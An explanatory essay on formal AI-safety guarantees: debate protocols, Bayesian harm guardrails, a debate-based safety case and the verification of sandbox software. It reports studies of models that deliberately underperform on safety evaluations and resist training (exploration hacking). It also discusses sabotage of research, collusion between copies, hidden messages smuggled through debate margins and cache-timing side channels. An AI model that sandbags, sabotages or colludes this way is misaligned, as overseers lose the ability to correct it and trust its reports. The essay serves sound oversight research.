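The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a standard result lets us rewrite any such problem as the question of whether there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, with the whole exchange passing an easy check at the end. This question describes a debate in which Alice makes the first statement, Bob replies, and the judge runs the check. Alice can always win if the answer is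 yes, and Bob can if it is no.

The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Their proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting. In their small test, two programs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

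### A long calculation with one false step

Suppose a company has 1,048,576 customer complaints and wants to know how many describe a safety problem. Only a person can decide whether a complaint counts, though an AI can predict what the person would decide. Alice answers 31,407. The correct number is 31,406, because Alice has counted complaint number 700,000, which is about a late delivery. The debate could go like this:

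1. Alice states the running total after the first 524,288 complaints.
2. Bob has also counted, and finds that this total is right. Bob therefore says that the mistake is in the second half.
3. Alice states the running total at the middle of that half, and Bob again chooses the half with the mistake.
4. After 20 rounds, only complaint 700,000 is left. The judge reads it and rules against Alice.

The judge reads only one complaint instead of a million. Alice can't escape detection by choosing the running totals cleverly, because if the count for a range is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too.

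Here, Bob only had to count the complaints once. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols with this property in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The protocols are doubly efficient because the honest debater does only about as much work as solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. In one protocol, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob names one line, and the judge checks only that line. This version allows cross-examination, meaning the judge can read selected parts of the debate and question separate copies of each debater.

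The table gives the bounds, up to constant factors, for a calculation that takes T steps and S units of memory, when the questions put to people have length l.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Full calculation with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| The same, when people's judgements vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

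These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater always wins in the first two rows and wins at least 60% of the time in the third. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. Almost the same bounds apply if Alice first has to propose a solution, such as a plan, and the calculation is a check of that solution.

K measures how much the final answer depends on small changes in human opinion. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the chance that the calculation ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ. At each step that needs a human judgement, Alice states the chance that a person would say yes. If Bob disputes one of these figures, the judge puts that question to many people. With K equal to 1, the published protocol needs a constant but large number of answers to the disputed question, about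 20 million, though a developer would probably accept a rougher estimate. K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can settle a debate about a calculation made of 1,048,576 simple logical operations by reading only 23 bits. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob disputes and three to check it. The paper also proves that, if the debaters are all-powerful, the judge never has to read more than a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the input, to settle a problem that debate can decide efficiently.

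Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to focus on parts of an argument that neither has worked through in full.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

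Suppose Bob has no time to count the complaints, but knows from a reliable separate record that the total is 31,406. If Alice gives a different total, Bob can be sure she is wrong without knowing which half contains the mistake, and Alice may not know either. If Bob has to guess which half each time, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem, when they tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, but neither side could find the flaw. A fairly general way to do this is to pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue that this claim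 supports the answer, and then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still deny this by choosing a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number.

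A judge could learn to distrust that trick, but the flawed physics arguments were harder to reject because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find any flaw, either because the argument is short or because many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. If they are right, lying is sometimes much easier than refuting a lie, and we can learn little from the PSPACE theorem about debaters with limited computing power.

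### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

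In the last round, let p be Bob's probability that the subclaim is true, and let v be 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. Alice receives v − p for saying "too low", p − v for saying "too high" and nothing for "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds have a similar reward, which compares Bob's previous estimate with what his new estimates imply, so inconsistency lowers Bob's reward. Alice also receives a starting reward, which is larger on average if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

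Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, but both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. As far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. Bob therefore assigns a 90% probability to each subclaim and zero to all ten being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice could gain on average only by knowing something about where the factor is.

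The main theorem bounds Alice's expected reward using the number of levels, d, and a measure of how fragile the argument is, ρ, which is explained below. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Wrong answers reduce Alice's reward. If Alice sometimes gives them, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average reward to at most the fraction of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small amount that Bob can reduce with more computation.

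A second theorem turns this into a statement about optimal play, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as possible. It has two conditions: Alice can answer every subclaim, and the argument is no more fragile than ρ. To guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly with ρ = 4 and d = 5, each condition can fail on only about 2 questions in a million, and the debaters' rewards must be within about 2 millionths of the best they could get. The theorem does not establish whether real training can come that close, or which questions make up the other 5%.

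Bob's strategy may also require a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good strategy exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

### Which arguments are stable enough?

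An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority finds. Overturning it would require errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on every one of 100 steps, a single error in a random step is enough to overturn it, even though each step has only a 1% chance of containing that error, so ρ is 100.

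A claim about the exact number of safety complaints is therefore very unstable, because one mistake changes the count. The claim that at least 2% of the complaints concern safety is stable, because the true share is about 3% and it would take more than 10,000 mistakes to make the claim look false.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, Alice loses even when the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that their protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because Bob can defeat false arguments either way. But a system that can't defend many of its correct answers may not be worth using. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. The researchers suggest that debaters could supply these proofs in Lean and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The AI Security Institute hopes for theorems for turning unstable arguments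 into stable ones, and wants experiments on how often instability is a problem in practice.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found the mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. A machine-checked proof, like the one the 2023 team wrote in Lean for its theorem about varying human judgements, would probably have exposed the error sooner.

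### A stronger protocol and its limit

The same three researchers then helped to design a simpler game, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers all of them. If the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit ρ, Bob can show this and win immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

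Suppose Alice defends the 2% claim by listing 31,406 safety complaints, when 20,972 would be enough. If the claim is false, at least 10,435 of the listed complaints must be wrong, so Bob can pick one at random, without knowing which are wrong, and find an error about a third of the time. If Alice lists exactly 20,972, a single error would overturn the claim, and Bob can object that it is too fragile.

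Over d levels, this protocol catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024 for each debate, so about 3,100 debates would catch it with 95% probability. Checking every endpoint of the argument would take far more work, because with 99 subclaims at each level there are about 9.5 billion of them. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the 2025 theorem covers only an average over questions. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

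They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can ask people for verdicts but can't examine how they reach them. In the same example, Bob and the judge together would need at least 922 verdicts, including any that Bob predicts, to be right 95% of the time. This assumes that the argument is equally fragile at every level and that each endpoint is a different question. If each conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims, ρ is 99, and the minimum is close to one verdict for each of the 9.5 billion endpoints. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about long, fragile arguments was therefore largely justified.

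### Checking a single AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of which tells the truth. They use a single untrusted AI, which has to convince a verifier that a calculation that uses human judgements has a certain result. Earlier work showed that no method can do this efficiently for every such calculation, because the result may depend on every judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample. Their most efficient protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε.

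*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to do this, which works because an AI is a program. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because it has no record of that question. In an experiment, a small image classifier stood in for the human judge. The verifier typically needed about 76 judgements to check calculations that used up to 67 million judgements, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, so it would be risky to rely on it for an agent with internet access.

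Both results bound a probability and don't depend on training reaching an optimum. Guan and colleagues' bound holds whatever the AI is trying to achieve and however much computing power it has, but it requires someone to write down the exact calculation in advance. That is possible for counting complaints, but nobody can do it for a question such as whether a research plan is safe. In a debate, Alice can work out how to divide the question as the debate proceeds.

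### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can make only true claims and still choose which ones to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied this in the 2023 protocol for varying human judgements. The judge accepts the probabilities stated by one debater, Alice, if they are close enough to the human answers, which means within about 1 in 600 when K equals 1. Alice can use that margin in every round to convey information unrelated to the question. The total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while her chance of winning hardly changes. An extra check for persistent bias limits this strategy but doesn't rule out hidden messages.

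An AI has the same freedom whenever a task has many correct solutions, which is why ARIA's gatekeeper design requires proof that a solution is unique. The AI Security Institute instead wants a search method that picks among correct solutions with the right kind of randomness, so that the AI can't exploit the choice. The institute still lists finding such a method as an open problem.

Debate also cannot generally hide the solution itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power. The extended result rules out a general way to stop the opponent and the judge from recovering the solution together. This could matter if the solution is a trade secret or dangerous to know.

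Finally, the theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth. If people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, optimal debaters will learn to give the wrong answer. The institute's team proposes assuming that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would then report uncertainty whenever errors on those questions could reverse the result. Someone would still have to estimate the size of the fraction.

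## What do guarantees in the limit say about a model that has actually been trained?

The debate theorems assume nearly optimal play, which real training may not reach. Another family of guarantees has the same gap. These guarantees concern an AI that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and becomes reliable as it sees more data.

### Choosing a cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, those who are wrong may pull the average below the true risk. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result can't be lower than the true risk.

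A single theory that exaggerates the danger could then block everything, so the method weights the theories by the evidence. Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave to what was observed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so theories that predict badly lose weight.

The guardrail, which decides what actions the AI may take, ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The main bound is:

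**If α < δ × (the true theory's prior), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any theory the guardrail keeps.**

The bound applies to every action at every moment, and the guardrail blocks any action whose highest estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose three theories about a chemical process start with equal weights. After some experiments their weights are 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of an explosion under each is 0.1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. The guardrail can then drop the third theory, and the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.33%, so the third theory stays and the bound rises to 50%.

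This bound doesn't require unlimited data. A simpler bound, for independent observations from an unchanging source, uses the single theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm. This simpler bound holds only after some number of observations, which the proof doesn't give.

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates, and the first also depends on that theory's prior weight. A common prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guardrail then has to keep considering theories with almost no support, and some of those will predict disaster from nearly any action.

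Keeping unlikely theories can help a guardrail prevent sensor tampering. Until something interferes with the sensors, data alone can't distinguish a theory about when harm happens from a theory about when the sensors record harm. A cautious guardrail keeps both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

### A slot machine that explodes

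Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a small game in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. The payouts depend on a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous.

The results are averages over 10,000 games. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 1 in 20,000, which is close to 0, where the guardrail blocks almost every action.

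At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because it overestimated the risk of safer actions. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to protect the agent when its threshold allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

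### From exact probabilities to a trained network

A computer can do the exact calculation for 1,024 theories. For theories of the real world, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and the risks, and the theorem does not cover the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They particularly worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

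In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and a larger team proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would predict what happens in the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and rejecting the action if the chance is too high. Bengio is now developing it at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal.

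LawZero published a safety case for the predictor in July 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on two main design choices. The first is to convert most training text into statements about who said what, so the predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society made a claim, not that the claim is true. The second is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so that training gives it no reason to manipulate anyone.

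Their argument for accuracy assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the exact Bayesian probabilities as training continues. Until then, they recommend a safety margin. If the network's estimate is within e of the exact probability, an estimate below h − e shows that the exact probability is below h. The margin works well for moderate risks, but if e is 0.001 and h is one in a million, h − e is negative and no estimate can be low enough to pass. A guardrail against very rare catastrophes would therefore need a network whose error is smaller than h.

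The argument for safety doesn't wait for the limit. It covers the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let through too much additional harm even with its guardrail in place:

**P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R**

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact probabilities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks' weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion at any stage of training.

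The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

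They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R may still be larger than the example suggests, because a network that had learned one wrong rule, such as that friendly conversations are harmless, could make all 10,000 errors at once. Nobody can compute C or R for a real network. Sampling random networks won't show how many accurate predictors are dangerous, because random networks practically never reach the low loss of a trained one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments could show R is too large but couldn't establish on their own that it is small.

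LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by what the exact Bayesian calculation would predict from the available data, and that prediction may miss a hazard.

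Much of the system also remains to be built. The safety case lists requirements for converting the training text but doesn't provide a finished method. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models.

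### A safety case for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI for its own AI research. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take a human one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

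The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers to at most a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

### Has training reached the optimum?

When the debaters' scores stop rising, a developer can tell that training has settled, but it may have settled at a point where both debaters play badly and neither can improve by a small change. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can solve a related type of game efficiently if all the strategies fit in a table. A large network has too many strategies to fit in one, and nobody has proved that ordinary training would find the best ones in a realistic time.

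They suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model fails to try certain behaviours in training, possibly on purpose, so training can't reward or correct them. Debate uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviours that the model has tried and that earned a high reward. Suppose a debater could win with an honest counterargument but makes it only once in a billion debates. There is a 99.9% chance that the counterargument never appears in a million training debates. The scores then level off just as they would if the debater had nothing left to learn.

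In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues tested whether a model can resist training this way. They taught models with 14 billion weights to underperform on certain tasks. In a programming test, one version passed about 65% of test cases normally but only about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code. The model's performance stayed roughly flat in the safety evaluations and normal elsewhere. A version with less training to underperform soon began to recover. Models that were only told to underperform didn't resist for long either.

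These models were fairly easy to detect. Another AI could distinguish them from models that were simply less capable, even when it saw only their final answers. Adding a little random noise to a model's weights sometimes improved its performance, which also revealed that it was hiding ability. Training on examples of good answers restored the hidden programming ability within about 100 steps, because the model no longer had to find those answers itself. This would be harder with a superhuman debater, since people may not have examples of the arguments it is withholding.

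Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. When the prompt included only the fact that they were in training, the models rarely tried exploration hacking. With more information and encouragement, some did, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points. In another experiment, 12 models could read about their training in files they found while working. An AI judge classified 18% to 23% of the runs as exploration hacking, depending on how much information the files contained.

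Those rates are too low to defeat training, because the model can still learn from the other attempts. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models could reason about resisting but were not inclined to resist consistently. This is reassuring about models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but developers have since released much more capable ones. The deliberately trained models also came from a single family and reasoned openly, so their detection rates may not apply to a model that hides its reasoning.

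Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", or evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing well. They also suggest training a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring. They admit they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in the safety case.

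### Are the judgements good enough?

The second claim compares debate with an infeasible process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each endpoint. The theorems concern whether debate gives the same result as that process, so a developer also has to show that the result is true.

Some true claims may be hard to defend step by step. An experienced researcher, for example, may sense that a project will fail but be unable to break that judgement into subclaims. A false claim could also survive if a debater uses the same word with different meanings in different parts of the argument, because a judge who sees only one of those parts won't notice. The prover-estimator protocol doesn't guard against this.

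Most verdicts in the safety case would come from an AI imitating human judges, because training needs more verdicts than people could give. Random mistakes should average out, but the AI could add consistent biases of its own to those of the people it imitates. It might also deliberately misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

Buhl and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed. Debates between people, and between language models, have made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In most of these experiments, the judge had to answer questions about a long text that only the debaters could read, so a debater could quote the passage that settled the question. Experiments in which the judge has nearly the same information as the debaters haven't shown this benefit.

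That second situation is closer to the one in the safety case, where a judge of superhuman research may have all the data and still not understand the argument. Quotations will not help the judge understand it. Most experiments also used simple debates with few levels, so they provide little evidence about the long chains of subclaims in the theorems. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in subjects such as mathematics, where people can check the answers, but success there may not extend to questions without checkable answers.

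### Why the stakes have to be low

A model that gave honest answers in training may behave differently in use, because it gets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. The third claim therefore relies on continued training. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the company retrains the system after every k decisions.

Suppose a single decision can do at most ρ units of harm. If the training signal is perfect, the total harm over T decisions, compared with what an aligned system would have done, grows no faster than

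**ρ × k × √T**

up to a constant factor. Take k and that factor as 1, and count each error as one unit of harm. A million decisions then allow about 1,000 errors, an average of 0.1%. That is tolerable if each error wastes an hour of computing time. If one of the thousand could help to cause a pandemic, the low average is useless.

As the system makes more decisions, the allowed error rate falls but the total number of allowed errors rises. Over a trillion decisions, the guarantee allows a million errors. That is 0.0001% of decisions, but it gives a thousand times as many chances for a fatal error as the first million decisions do. A limit like Russell's applies to whether the catastrophe happens at all, so a lower error rate doesn't help to meet it. Slower retraining also raises the total. With k at 100, the guarantee allows 100,000 errors in the first million decisions.

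The square-root bound applies only if debate always rewards the right answer. If even the best debaters are wrong on a fraction ε′ of questions, Buhl and colleagues add a term, ρε′T, that grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ε′ at 1%, this term allows another 10,000 errors over a million decisions, ten times as many as the square-root term, and the average error rate stays around 1% however long the system runs.

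A setting is low-stakes if no single error is catastrophic and further training can correct errors in time. To show that their data centre qualifies, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, then ask how many errors successful sabotage would need. If it needs 20 and each run involves 2,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1% gives an average of two errors per run, far fewer than 20.

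But a model that chooses when to misbehave needn't spread its errors evenly. Over 1,000 runs, the same rate allows 2,000 errors, so the model could sabotage 100 runs and make no errors in the rest. Retraining would prevent this only if debate caught the errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that the runs can't coordinate, and reset the data centre to make coordination harder. They acknowledge that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

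They would also put the final paper through several more debates and use it only if it passed every one. This protects against a judge's random mistakes, but it adds very little if all the debates share a blind spot.

### One part of a larger argument

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from debate. They want to combine debate with other evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and studies of its internal activity. Several independent arguments might then make a decent safety case even if each has flaws, but they would have to fail for different reasons. For example, a model that recognised every test could mislead its testers and also know when to debate honestly.

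In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail because retraining comes too late. One idea is to run the debates before the system acts, to help choose among many actions it proposes. This should reduce the harm but not eliminate it. Another idea is to find the situations in which a model would behave badly and include them in training. Buhl and colleagues also hope that the remaining errors will tend to be minor. That seems plausible for unintentional errors, but a model trying to cause harm would make its errors on the decisions that mattered most.

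They are far from confident in these ideas. They see the most direct use of their safety case as letting an early, carefully isolated system do the research needed to make later systems safe. A single faulty experiment in that research may do little harm. But if a company built its next frontier model on a subtly wrong safety result, the error would no longer be low-stakes, so people would need another way to check the result first.

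## What has been proved about the software around AI systems?

The safety case for debate relies on a data centre with no outside connection, which only the finished research should leave. The operating system, network and access controls have to stop the AI from getting anything else out. Programmers wrote this software to a plan, so it is much easier to verify than a neural network's weights. But until recently, proofs took so much expert labour that very few systems had them.

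### seL4 and HACMS

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs and controls which of them can communicate. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, its central theorem is that the code does exactly what its specification says, for every input.

The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof for every line of C, with each person verifying an average of about two lines of C per working day. At that pace, verifying the Linux kernel, which has roughly 40 million lines, would take more than 90,000 person-years.

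The original proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler translated the C code faithfully and that the processor behaved as documented. It also assumed that the start-up code and some short passages of hand-written machine code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. Further theorems showed that a program can read or change only the data it has a right to, which is what a sandbox needs. These theorems don't cover timing, so two isolated programs could still communicate if one varied how heavily it used the processor's shared memory cache and the other measured how much its own work slowed down.

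DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to separate its flight controls from less critical programs. Professional hackers then had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with control of its camera software, but never reached the flight controls.

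This is encouraging because the hackers began inside the system, as an untrusted AI would. But they were one team with six weeks, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could search for much longer. A longer search can't make a proved theorem false, but it can find that one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold in the real system.

Few other systems were verified after the first ones. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from a company that specialises in formal verification, describes the results as "islands of trust", because the proofs were expensive and seldom connected to each other. A verified kernel can isolate a faulty network program but can't fix its faults.

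### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software with fuzzers. For each library, programmers have written at least one fuzz harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had used these harnesses as the basis for theorems. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper that examines the project's approach, sets out the procedure. With the details of the theorem that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports, it runs as follows:

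1. The engineers compile a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
2. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
3. The theorem states that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code).
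4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

With the added checks, the theorem only has to rule out crashes, so nobody has to define what a font reader or an image decoder should do, and nearly the same statement works for every library. The theorem covers far more inputs than testing could, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

A proof about compiled code also doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. The compiled program contains every library it uses, so the proof has to cover those too. In the verified version of zlib, the buffer overflow was in the Lean runtime, which the proof assumed was correct. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that verifying source code requires a separate model of each programming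 language, whereas compiled programs can all share one model of the machine.

Claude proved the property for 239 harness entry points in 123 libraries. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

An AI allowed to patch a program could cheat by making it ignore its input and exit, because such a program will never crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged all patches for auditing. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude couldn't prove, and has invited others to check the work.

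Published counts of the proof's length differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while Keles writes of a billion lines. Even the lower count is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and reading that many lines at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost six years.

This is a major advance on seL4 in proof writing, but the theorems are much weaker. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas the no-crash theorem would hold even for an image decoder that turned every picture into a black square.

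### The machine in the theorem

The theorems describe single-threaded programs (which run one sequence of instructions at a time) with a fixed memory budget, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges this. Compiling the same source code for a laptop produces a different program, which the theorems don't cover.

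Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, has begun to close this gap with a Lean model of programs on x86. The function strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, shows how much harder this is. It has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version from musl, the small C library that Anthropic used, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that glibc selects on the team's processor. glibc also calls strcmp before the program's own code begins.

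About six weeks after starting, the team published a proof that covers every run of one small program. If a run reaches the program's main function, it ends in a specified way. The proof allows a crash during start-up but limits what the program may output in that case. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's virtual machine, that certain requests to Linux for memory always succeed, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. These assumptions are reasonable for a first result, but a data centre that ran the program on another type of processor would need a new argument.

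### One way of using a library

A proof about a harness covers only the way that harness uses a library. *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can hold while the library still has bugs.

Suppose an image library lets programs read a picture's thumbnail and full version in either order, but corrupts memory if a program reads the full version first. A harness that always reads the thumbnail first will never trigger the bug, whatever file it receives. The no-crash theorem is true of the harness, but an application that reads the full version first is still vulnerable.

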